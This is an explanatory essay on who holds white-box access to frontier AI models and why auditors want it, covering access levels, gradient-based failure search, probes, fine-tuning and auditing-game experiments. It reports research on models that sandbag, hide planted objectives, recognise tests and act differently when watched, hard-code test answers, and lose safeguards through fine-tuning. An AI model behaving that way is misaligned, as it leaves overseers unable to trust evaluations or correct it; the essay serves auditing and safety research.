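# Who has white-box access to frontier AI models: developers, auditors, governments and researchers

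## What white-box access is, and why the optimistic argument needs it

White-box access to an AI model is the ability to look inside the model and alter it, as well as use it. The term comes from software testing, where white-box testers can read a program's source code and black-box testers can only run the program. White-box access is scarcest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build most of them. These companies keep the files that define their strongest models on machines they control, and everyone else sends in a question or task and gets back an answer.

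In 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope based an argument for optimism on this kind of access. They said an AI should be easier to shape than a child because people can read and change every number inside an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Their critics mostly doubt that such shaping would work on AI far more capable than people. The argument also leaves open who does the reading and changing.

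### A single step of training

A neural network is a calculation that turns input numbers, such as an encoded sentence, into output numbers through many rounds of multiplying and adding. The *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

The simplest example is a model with one weight, w, that computes y = w·x. Suppose w = 2. Given the input x = 3, the model outputs 6, but the developer wanted 5. The developer squares the difference to get an error of 1, then calculates the *gradient*, which is the rate at which the error changes as w changes. Here it equals 2 × (output − target) × x, or 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. Because the gradient is positive, raising w would increase the error, so the developer lowers it. *Gradient Descent*, a set of course notes from Towson University, gives the general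 rule, which is to multiply the gradient by a small step size and subtract the result from the current weights. With a step size of 0.05, w moves from 2 to 2 − 0.05 × 6 = 1.7. The model then outputs 5.1, and the squared error drops from 1 to 0.01. A second step brings w to 1.67 and the output to 5.01.

Developers train large models by repeating this step on billions of weights at once, using an algorithm called backpropagation to compute the gradient for all of them together. Nobody can measure the error over every input a model might receive, so developers estimate it from a sample of training data.

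*Fine-tuning* is the same procedure applied to a finished model. If the model with w = 2 had been finished, changing w to 1.7 would have been fine-tuning. That change corrected the answer for x = 3, but it also shifted the answer for x = 10 from 20 to 17, although nobody had checked whether 20 was wrong. Such side effects are much harder to foresee with billions of weights than with one, and a good part of the dispute over Belrose and Pope's argument is about how training affects behaviour outside the training sample.

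Real networks have many stages, and the numbers that pass between stages are called *activations*. If we add a second weight, v = 1, after the first, the model computes h = w·x and then y = v·h. For the input 3, the activation h is 6. A user never sees h, and it changes with the input while the weights stay the same. The gradient for v is 2 × (output − target) × h, which is 12 here, so the developer needs the activation to compute it.

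Someone outside the company sees only that 3 goes in and 6 comes out. With a single weight, this person could divide to find that w is 2, but that method fails on a network with billions of weights in many layers. Even knowing w, they could not change it to 1.7 on the developer's machine. They can still learn how the error depends on the input. Sending 3.01 returns 6.02, which raises the squared error against the target from 1 to about 1.04, so the error grows by roughly 4 for each unit of *input*. That helps in a search for inputs that make a model fail, but the outsider still cannot change the weight slightly and measure the effect.

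### Five levels of access and three rights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into five levels, including the following three. With *black-box access*, a person can send the system inputs they have written and analyse the outputs. *Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the inside, such as selected activations or the probability of each possible next word, and how much it shows varies widely. *White-box access* is full access to the weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune the model.

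The other two terms are the paper's own. *De facto white-box access* lets someone run any analysis on a model indirectly, for example through an interface to the developer's servers, without being able to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues list the evaluation techniques that each level permits, and the only difference between de facto and full white-box access is the entry for copying the weights. *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how a developer made and deployed the model: training data, source code, documentation, deployment details, and the results of internal tests. It is independent of the other four kinds of access, since someone can have all of a model's weights without being able to examine its training data, or have the complete training records and perhaps no way to query the model.

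"Access" can also mean the right to read a model's internals, to change them, or to copy the weights and take them away. Someone may have one of these rights without having all three.

| Access level | Read the internals | Change the weights | Copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | No | No | No |
| Grey-box | In part | Usually not | No |
| De facto white-box | Yes, through an interface | Yes, on the developer's machines | No |
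| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside-the-box | No, but records of how the model was made | No | No |

Some commercial services already separate these rights. OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through an interface that let customers change the model's behaviour with their own examples but not read its weights, which stayed on OpenAI's servers.

Reading and copying are less distinct than they look in the table. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer could probably show auditors a small subset of the weights at little risk, but that showing them the products of weights and incoming activations might let them reconstruct the weights. In the toy model, anyone who learns that x is 3 and w·x is 6 can work out that w is 2. An interface that withholds the weights may therefore still reveal them, depending on what else it returns.

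The distinction matters because a developer can switch off an interface at any time but cannot recall a copied file. Anyone who holds the file can run the model, fine-tune away its safeguards and pass it on.

### The argument in its own terms

Belrose was the first to set out the argument, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay against proposals to halt AI development. People correct bad behaviour by noticing a fault, choosing a remedy and applying it. With humans and animals, they cannot act directly on the cause in the brain. Brain scans measure electrical activity and blood flow only coarsely, and implanted electrodes cover a tiny fraction of the human brain's 86 billion neurons. Parents therefore rely on example, reward and punishment. Belrose finds these methods strikingly effective, since most people turn out reasonably pro-social. But no given intervention is guaranteed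 to push behaviour in the intended direction, and children often do the opposite of what their parents tell them.

Belrose argues that neural networks are different because "we have full read-write access to their internals" and can analyse and manipulate them at almost no cost. Backpropagation finds the direction to change the weights that most improves performance on any criterion the developer specifies. Her boldest claim is that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick". A child can hide a motive from a parent, but gradient descent's calculation runs through everything the network computes, including any concealed plans. A secret plan to kill the user would not improve the score, and gradient descent tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, so training should make such a plan less likely. She sees a crude natural version of this in animals' reward systems, which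 use simple rules to adjust neural circuits directly and reliably give humans parental instincts and empathy for friends.

Pope and Belrose's joint essay, *AI is easy to control* (2023), adds that developers fully control what a model perceives, can run many trials in simulated environments, and can reset the model's memory each time, so every experiment is reproducible and the AI cannot adapt to it (quoted in Byrnes, 2023, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next.

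Developers can adjust a model's weights without understanding what they mean. Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose, separates two facts that he hopes both sides can accept. The first is that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model answers "apple" rather than "banana". The second is that anyone who trains such a model can view every weight and activation and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even to a mouse brain. The optimistic argument depends on the second fact. In the toy example, the developer lowered w from 2 to 1.7 without any theory of what w stood for. Slow progress in interpretability, the study of what a network's internals represent, therefore does not refute the argument, although it does limit how useful it is to read the internals. Byrnes thinks that neither fact alone should make anyone optimistic or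 pessimistic.

Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, disputes the claim about deception. Training responds to the score, so a capable model with some unrelated goal could work out that a high score serves that goal. It would then score well whatever the goal was, and gradient descent would have nothing to correct. Samin adds that being able to read and write weights is not the same as controlling what an AI thinks about. Belrose's appeal to simplicity is a partial answer to the deception argument, since a model that pretends needs machinery for pretending, but how much complexity that machinery adds in a large network is an empirical question. Both essays argue from general properties of training. Settling the question for a particular model would require evidence about that model, including some from inside it.

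### Whose access the argument requires

For a closed-weight model, one whose developer doesn't release the weights, the "we" in Belrose's sentence means the company's staff and whomever they let in, though it reads as humanity. Belrose's example of a model that people "can already align pretty well" is GPT-4. OpenAI kept its weights private, so alignment researchers outside the company could not use the tools she describes on it.

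Defenders of the argument have a reply that succeeds on the narrow question of whether a powerful tool for shaping AI exists. They claim that people can shape an AI far more directly than they can shape a person, and this requires only that somebody has access. When one developer overwrote w, the output changed for everyone who used the model afterwards, and showing w to ten more people would not have made the step more accurate. The contrast with brains also holds, since no one has this kind of access to a human brain.

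The optimistic argument does not show that the developer has shaped its AI well. The developer picks the criterion, the training sample and the moment to stop. Byrnes similarly argues that people could fail to use even an easy technical solution, because of competition among developers or carelessness. So even if AI is easy to shape, the conclusion that a particular AI is safe depends on a claim about what its developer did, and people outside the company have reason to want that claim checked. As of January 2024, according to Casper and colleagues, developers carried out most evaluations of proprietary models themselves and disclosed the methods and results selectively.

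Outsiders can check some claims by querying the model, but queries cannot cover every input. For example, the models y = 1.7x and y = 0.2x + 4.5 both output 5.1 when x is 3, but when x is 10 the first outputs 17 and the second 6.5. Someone who tests only at x = 3 cannot tell them apart without reading the weights. The disagreement between Belrose and Samin raises the same problem, because a model that has adopted its developer's aims and a model that plays along to score well could give identical answers in every test. Any difference would then be in the weights and activations, which an independent checker needs permission to examine. Permission would not guarantee an answer, since a real network is far harder to read than two coefficients, but without it the checker has only the outputs and the developer's claims.

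Belrose's essay also gives a reason to let many groups study the strongest models. She argues that alignment research improves through feedback from real systems, and that it went badly before 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on and produced theories that did not hold up. She warns that a pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. If she is right, researchers who can only query the best models already face a milder form of this problem. They can run full experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download, but must hope the results carry over to the best ones. Limited access also restricts the reproducibility that Pope and Belrose praise, since a company can repeat its own experiment freely but a rival group needs access to the same model.

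This second reason is weaker than the first. A large developer employs many researchers, who can disagree and catch one another's mistakes, so wider access adds to a process that already exists in-house. But more in-house work does not make the developer's checks independent.

Neither purpose obviously requires handing out copies of the weights. Independent checkers need to read the model's internals and sometimes fine-tune it, and outside researchers need much the same. De facto white-box access would in principle allow this without a copy. But an auditor who works through the developer's interface has to trust that the model behind it is the one the public uses. Holding the weights would at least let a suspicious auditor be sure which model the tests were run on.

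## What internal access lets an auditor do that queries do not

Most outside checks of closed-weight models consist of sending prompts and studying the answers. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more, because prompts are unlikely to uncover some failures. They say that searching for failures with gradients, reading activations, and fine-tuning all require access to the model's internals. Another argument for internal access has become stronger since they wrote, because recent models can often detect when they are being tested.

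### What queries miss

Testers cannot query a model with every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. Guessing is an unreliable way to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards. It is also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many tests it takes to find a rare trigger. If a share ε of test inputs contain the trigger, the chance that m random tests all miss it is (1 − ε)^m, or roughly e^(−mε). A tester therefore needs 1/ε tests on average to find the trigger once, and ln(1/η)/ε tests to reduce the chance of missing it to η. If one test input in a million contains the trigger, a tester needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of finding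 it.

A well-funded auditor could run three million automated tests, but nobody knows ε in advance, and an input that is rare in testing may be common in use. For example, a company might test a self-driving car on few snowy roads and then sell it to someone who lives where it snows. Suppose the trigger appears in one test input per million but in half of real ones, and always leads to harm. A tester who runs 100,000 tests has about a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger, and will then get the same results as for a harmless model. Srivastava proves that any estimate of the harm rate from those tests will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the two models. Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help if the trigger could be anywhere. Real testers usually have some idea where to look, so these are worst-case figures.

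Casper and colleagues also object that queries do not let a tester study the parts of a system separately. A tester who receives a refusal may not know whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference matters because a thief who copied the weights would get the model without the filter. Another of their objections is that the choice of tests shapes the result. A model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is still biased, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw.

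The third complaint is that queries don't reliably show why a model gave an answer. A language model will give a reason if asked, but the reason often has little to do with the computation that produced the answer. Testers can instead change part of the input and see how the output changes, but this too can misidentify the cause. If the cause of a fault is unknown, the main remedy is to train the model on the examples that went wrong, which may not fix the fault for other inputs.

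### Searching for failures with gradients

To search for an input that makes the model fail, the auditor starts with an ordinary input and a numerical measure of failure, such as the probability that an image classifier gives a particular wrong label. Backpropagation calculates how a small change to each number in the input would change that measure while the weights stay fixed. The auditor changes the input slightly in the direction that makes failure more likely, and repeats the step until the model fails or the search stops making progress.

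An outsider can estimate the same slopes by changing the input slightly and watching the output, as with the 3.01 sent to the one-weight model, but has to change each number in the input separately. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so an outsider would need about 150,000 queries to take a single step. Someone with internal access gets all the slopes from one backward pass through the network. For this reason, Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones.

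Text makes the search harder, because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog" for the auditor to move to. Partial solutions include using the gradient to pick out promising word changes and then trying them. These searches often produce strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would almost never write, so they find failures that manual testing would miss. Once the auditor has a failing input, anyone can confirm it with one query.

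Auditors can also use the gradient to change the activations, the numbers computed partway through the network, instead of the input. They then see whether the rest of the network produces something harmful. Activations vary continuously even in a language model, so this search avoids the difficulty that words are discrete, and some failures that depend on odd wording may correspond to a simple change in the activations. If no modest change causes harm, the auditor has stronger evidence of safety than a failed search over inputs would give. But the altered activations may not match any text that someone could type, in which case the failure will never occur.

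Neither version can prove that a model is safe, because a search may stall before it finds a failure that exists. Internal access to the target is also not always needed to find effective attacks. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who ran a gradient search on an open-weight model and then tried the result on the closed one. Prompts written by people are also competitive. With access to the target itself, the auditor doesn't have to rely on two models sharing a weakness.

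### Reading activations

The simplest interpretability tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input. The auditor collects prompts of two kinds, runs them through the model, records the activations and trains the probe to tell the two kinds apart. If the probe can also do this on new prompts, the activations contain information about the difference.

Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor may worry that a model answers differently when the user claims to be conservative or liberal. Queries only let the auditor collect answers and look for pandering, while access to activations lets the auditor test whether a probe can recover the user's politics from them. If no probe can, that is stronger evidence against this kind of pandering than any number of even-handed answers, because the model has nothing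 to base it on.

A capable language model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will very probably carry that fact in its activations, since the fact may be useful for following the conversation. A successful probe would then show only that the model could pander, which the auditor already suspected. A failed probe might mean only that the auditor chose too simple a classifier or the wrong layer. Probes can also learn something narrower than intended. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie-detecting probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training data but averaged 0.67 on new kinds, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

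Srivastava shows that the number of samples a white-box evaluator needs depends heavily on the accuracy of its probe. Let γ be the probe's accuracy on ordinary inputs plus its accuracy on inputs with the trigger, minus 1. To estimate the rate of harm to within an error r, with a chance η of a larger error, (18/(γ²r²)) × ln(12/η) samples are enough. If the probe is 90% accurate on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8, and about 62,000 samples are enough for an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence. At 60% accuracy, γ is 0.2 and the number rises sixteenfold, to nearly a million. The formula does not depend on how rare the trigger is in testing, which is an advantage over queries. Part of that advantage comes from better data, because Srivastava's white-box evaluator may also draw samples from real use and the black-box evaluator may not.

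Researchers in the more ambitious field of *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out the steps by which a network gets from input to output. They test a proposed step by altering the activations involved and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can show that there are none. A description of the computation could, just as the formula y = 1.7x gives the output for every x. Researchers have produced such descriptions for networks doing simple tasks. For large models, they have mostly extracted lists of *features*, which are patterns in the activations that seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. Casper and colleagues call scaling up the full analysis an open challenge.

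### Fine-tuning to find what a model can still do

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this often leaves the underlying knowledge in place. An auditor can look for that knowledge by fine-tuning the model on a small set of examples in which it complies, using the same gradient descent that the developer used. The auditor then repeats the original tests. If the model now does well at something it used to refuse or fail, the ability was probably already there before the fine-tuning.

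Auditors who can fine-tune a model can test whether further training removes its safeguards. This matters for any model that might leak or that customers can fine-tune. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. An auditor who relied on queries would have recorded the refusals without learning how easily training could remove them.

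Fine-tuning can teach a model a new ability as well as reveal one it already had. It is more plausible that the ability was dormant when the auditor used fewer examples and the new test differs more from them. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because fine-tuning a large model well takes carefully chosen settings, which developers may spend weeks or months finding. An auditor who fails to bring out an ability may have trained the model badly.

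### Records of how the model was made

The developer's training code and settings would spare the auditor much of that work. They are part of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box information, which mainly helps an auditor decide where to look. An auditor who learns that the developer trained a model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people knows which biases to test for. Internal test results show what the developer has already covered, and old versions of the weights help the auditor judge whether a claimed fix worked. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. An auditor would also need the training data to investigate whether someone had planted a backdoor in it.

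Some problems are much easier to see in a system's records than in the finished system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of Facebook's news feed, which from about 2017 weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook detected the problem only in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Anyone who read the ranking formula could have questioned the fivefold weighting from the start.

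However, an auditor cannot establish how a model behaves from records alone. Cen and Alur stress that the same data or training procedure can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2024 the main difficulty with queries was that testers might not guess the right input. A model that can tell testing from real use creates a worse problem, because the test itself affects the behaviour. In Srivastava's terms, the trigger is "nobody seems to be testing me", a condition rarely met in tests but almost always met elsewhere.

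*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the auditing organisation AVERI, bases an argument for internal access on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. Apollo tests frontier models for deception, and several of its staff helped write the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. In its summary of that paper, Apollo wrote that good behaviour is more reassuring when the evaluator also knows what produced it. Knowing the cause matters because a model that behaves well when it notices a test may not behave well afterwards.

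An experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 found evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and measured how often it then took covert actions. When they removed passages in which the model speculated about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

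The model in that experiment wrote its suspicions down, but auditing is harder when a model recognises a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on two successive Anthropic models. When the testers asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model spontaneously mentioned being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was declining.

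The question itself may have prompted Opus 4.6 to recognise the tests, so these figures do not prove that it had recognised them silently. Apollo's answer is to look at the activations, because it expects signs of awareness to be harder to train away there than in the text. It cites measurements that Anthropic took inside its own models, which found more awareness than the models expressed.

Apollo goes further and says evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. That may be a sensible precaution, but the evidence is more mixed. Donnelly and colleagues list studies that linked awareness to safer behaviour, and one in which its effect varied in size and direction between models. They also list a study by Amelie Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing expressions of awareness had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight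 models.

### Google's case for testing from outside

Google took the opposite view in its 2021 comments on the EU's draft AI Act. It wrote that there would "always be better methods" for verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote the remark and call it unsubstantiated.

Google's claim about source code is reasonable, but even if it is entirely right, it gives no reason to prefer queries to gradient search, probes or fine-tuning, which use the model's weights and activations. A neural network's source code mostly describes which multiplications and additions to carry out. For the one-weight model, it would read y = w·x without giving the value of w, which is 2. An auditor would learn more from a single query than from any amount of time studying that formula.

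On source code, the final law is close to Google's position. Under *Article 74* of the AI Act, authorities may see a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess compliance, and only after they have exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents or found it insufficient. For general-purpose models, the technology trade association CCIA Europe (2026) has since asked the European Commission to treat access through an interface as "the preferred method for safety evaluations" and any access to a model as a last resort. It says deeper access could expose trade secrets, which is a reason to limit access but doesn't make queries better at finding problems.

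Cen and Alur offer a better defence of black-box testing, which they want as a minimum for every audit. It produces evidence about the actual model on offer, which training data and code do not. Auditors can standardise it because the same test works on systems with different designs, and it costs less and reveals fewer secrets. They accept that it cannot show some things, such as the developer's intentions, and that some audits will need more.

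The o3 experiment is evidence against one of Cen and Alur's supporting claims, that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system would behave in practice. They argue that a firm's human recruiters could behave differently during an audit, but that an AI system has no opportunity to do so. Their claim remains a reasonable assumption for the simpler systems they mostly discuss, such as software that scores job applicants. Cen, Goyal and Ho have since found that internal access adds little to fairness audits and much more to detecting manipulation and lies.

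### How well interpretability works so far

A more serious objection is that auditors may gain access to activations but be unable to interpret them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a possibly widening gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. It says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, and it lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks.

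Donnelly and colleagues tested the use of internal access that matters most to Apollo's argument. Normally nobody knows whether a model has silently recognised a given prompt as a test, so they built a model that would reveal it. They fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to leave both the symbol and any talk of evaluation out of its reasoning. After this training, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to one set of exam questions, and in under 1% when the model was told in the prompt that the exchange was not an evaluation.

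The researchers tested whether three kinds of tool could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They tried ten probes, the Jacobian Lens (which translates activations into words the model is inclined to produce) and Activation Oracles (copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations). A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the point where the tools did best, the top version of each had a median score across four sets of prompts of 0.66 for the probes, 0.72 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.63 for the Activation Oracles. On one of the four sets, none of these versions did clearly better than chance.

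This is a poor result for tools that auditors are supposed to rely on, but it comes from a single model with an artificial habit. The symbol also tracked whether a prompt looked like an exam question more than whether it hinted at a safety test. It appeared in only 5% of answers to one set of harmful requests, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the tests where hidden awareness would be most dangerous.

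Access to activations also lets an auditor change them. The same researchers added a fixed pattern to the model's activations to push it towards treating a prompt as real use. This cut the symbol's frequency from 5% to 0.2% on the harmful requests, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on the exam questions. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that this was not an evaluation worked better, and that requires only black-box access. The sentence might work less well on a model that gives less weight to such claims, and changing the activations would then be more useful to an auditor.

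Much of Casper and colleagues' case for internal access holds even though interpretability is immature, because gradient search and fine-tuning, like training, do not require understanding what the weights mean. Casper and colleagues also argue that researchers outside the companies will struggle to improve auditing methods if they cannot try them on the models in question. They call internal access necessary for rigour but not sufficient, and warn that a poor black-box audit can create unwarranted trust in a model. A probe that misses deception could also create such trust.

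### Raw reasoning and models that do not refuse

Some of the access auditors want goes beyond ordinary queries but doesn't require seeing the model's weights or activations. Apollo Research asks for the full chain of thought, which developers often hide or summarise, and for versions of the model with weaker safeguards or no refusal training. Developers could provide both through an interface.

An auditor could learn a lot from the full chain of thought and a version of the model without refusal training. The chain of thought exposes any awareness of being tested that the model writes down, and it helps the auditor distinguish deliberate deception from a mistake. The o3 experiment needed the ability to edit that text but did not use the model's activations. With a model that has no refusal training, the auditor can ask directly for a dangerous task and see how well the model does it, which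 provides much of the information that would otherwise require fine-tuning. An argument for full white-box access has to show what it adds to these two.

The chain of thought helps auditors only while the model keeps writing its suspicions down. Apollo warns that safety training may make models better at concealing their reasoning. The fall in spontaneous mentions from 11.0% to 2.3% is consistent with that but doesn't establish it. If the chain of thought becomes less informative, activations are the obvious place to look next, but the results of Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the tools for reading them aren't ready.

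If the developer provides a model without refusal training, the auditor has to trust that it matches the released model in everything except its refusals. With fine-tuning access to the released model, the auditor could remove the refusals independently and check whether the result performs like the developer's version.

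## Experiments comparing audits with and without internal access

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can say whether the model is safe or the auditor missed something. Researchers therefore test auditors on models with a known fault, called *model organisms*. They fine-tune a model to misbehave in one particular way, usually train it to deny this, and then see whether auditors with different tools can identify the fault.

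Since 2025, several groups have used model organisms to compare kinds of access. Internal access helped most when the testers could fine-tune the model. Tools for reading activations usually helped less than having many varied prompts.

### Auditing games with human teams

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the results of a blind auditing game. They had trained a model to give whatever answers would get high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them identified it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

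This result doesn't show how much access to the weights helped. Auditors in the game used several techniques, including inspecting the features that a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool for splitting activations into recognisable concepts, found in the model (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, *The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026). But Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no internal access, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's side of the conversation. A team without weights or training data could have failed because it lacked either one. To isolate the effect of the weights, the organisers would have needed more than four teams, all equally skilled and differing only in access to the weights. The game also lacked a control model with no hidden objective, so it could not show how often the teams would raise a false alarm.

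Anthropic has since used the same kind of game to test *natural language autoencoders*, which describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents with the tool outperformed baselines and could succeed without seeing the training data. This is better evidence for internal access than the 2025 game because it tests access to activations separately from access to training data. However, Anthropic both developed the tool and trained the model it was tested on.

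*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added non-sandbagging models as decoys. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team, most of it from the UK AI Security Institute, prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbagging models.

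In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. In the second phase, it had up to 80 more hours and was allowed to fine-tune the models. It classified two of five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

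These phases don't cleanly compare black-box and white-box auditing, because the blue team already had probes in the first phase and the same people studied the same models in the second. The results for each technique are more useful. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, which defeated prompting and transcript reading. Probes were correct about one sandbagger on many of the tests, but the double negatives caused false alarms. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

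Restoring the ability may be enough for an auditor who mainly wants to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities may be easier to restore in a password-locked model than in one that underperforms because of its own goals.

### AuditBench

A human team cannot replay a game once it knows the answer, so these games produce few results. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and ran it 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

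The target models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, showed up in almost every conversation, while others were narrower, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit the behaviour. They report that before this training, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger method cut these rates to roughly 2% and 1%.

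In the baseline condition, the auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could only chat with the target. In every other condition it also had one extra tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of baseline audits.

The three best tools all used a second model to write many varied prompts, run them on the target and give the answers to the agent. With the first tool, the target continued raw text without the usual chat format, and the agent succeeded in 58.0% of audits. With the second, the target wrote the user's messages, and the agent succeeded in 53.2%. The third supplied the opening words of the target's answer, a technique called *prefilling*, and the agent succeeded in 51.6%. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these techniques, it did no better than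 with chat alone.

The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering and the *logit lens*, which shows the words a model would predict from its intermediate layers. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| How the target learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Average change in success with white-box tools |
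|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Roughly none |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

The averages understate the better white-box tools because they include one that did harm. "Honesty steering" pushes the activations in a direction associated with honest answers. It often made targets admit to faults they did not have, which wasted the agent's time. The tool's overall success rate was 22.3%. In the easiest group, it scored 11 points below chat alone, which implies that the other four white-box tools averaged about 51%. That is still well below the 86.6% that the raw-text tool reached in the same group.

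Reading the internals made a large difference in some cases. One target, trained on documents, was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent detected this in one of 16 audits. It succeeded in eight when a sparse autoencoder showed it features related to AI governance and criticism of governments. With activation oracles it succeeded in 14, though two of the black-box tools reached 15. For another target, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the white-box tools helped, but making the model write user messages did, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

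### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool without an agent and asked a judge model whether the output contained enough evidence to identify the planted behaviour. They also gave each tool to the agent and counted successful audits. Some tools did well in the first test but poorly in the second, a difference the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

Part of the explanation is that the agent underused good tools. In two thirds of the audits where it had the plain version of the raw-text tool, it never used the tool. It also sometimes failed to turn evidence into the right guess. One planted behaviour was to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions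 about puzzles and code. Checking a guess is easy, but the agent had to pick the right one from a huge number of possibilities.

The gap complicates the comparison between kinds of access, because the most successful tools came with a second model that did much of the agent's work. Sheshadri and colleagues filtered the output of the white-box tools to remove noise, but no second model used the activations to design follow-up experiments. So AuditBench partly measures how much help came with each tool. A more capable agent, or a person, might learn more from the same activations.

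The "black-box" tools in AuditBench also go beyond what an ordinary user can do. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) classes having the model continue a half-written user message as non-standard access, although it requires only text in and text out. An auditor limited to a chat window would be closer to the 35.5% baseline than to the 58%. Giving auditors these text functions looks like an easy first step for a developer that wants to improve outside audits without exposing internals.

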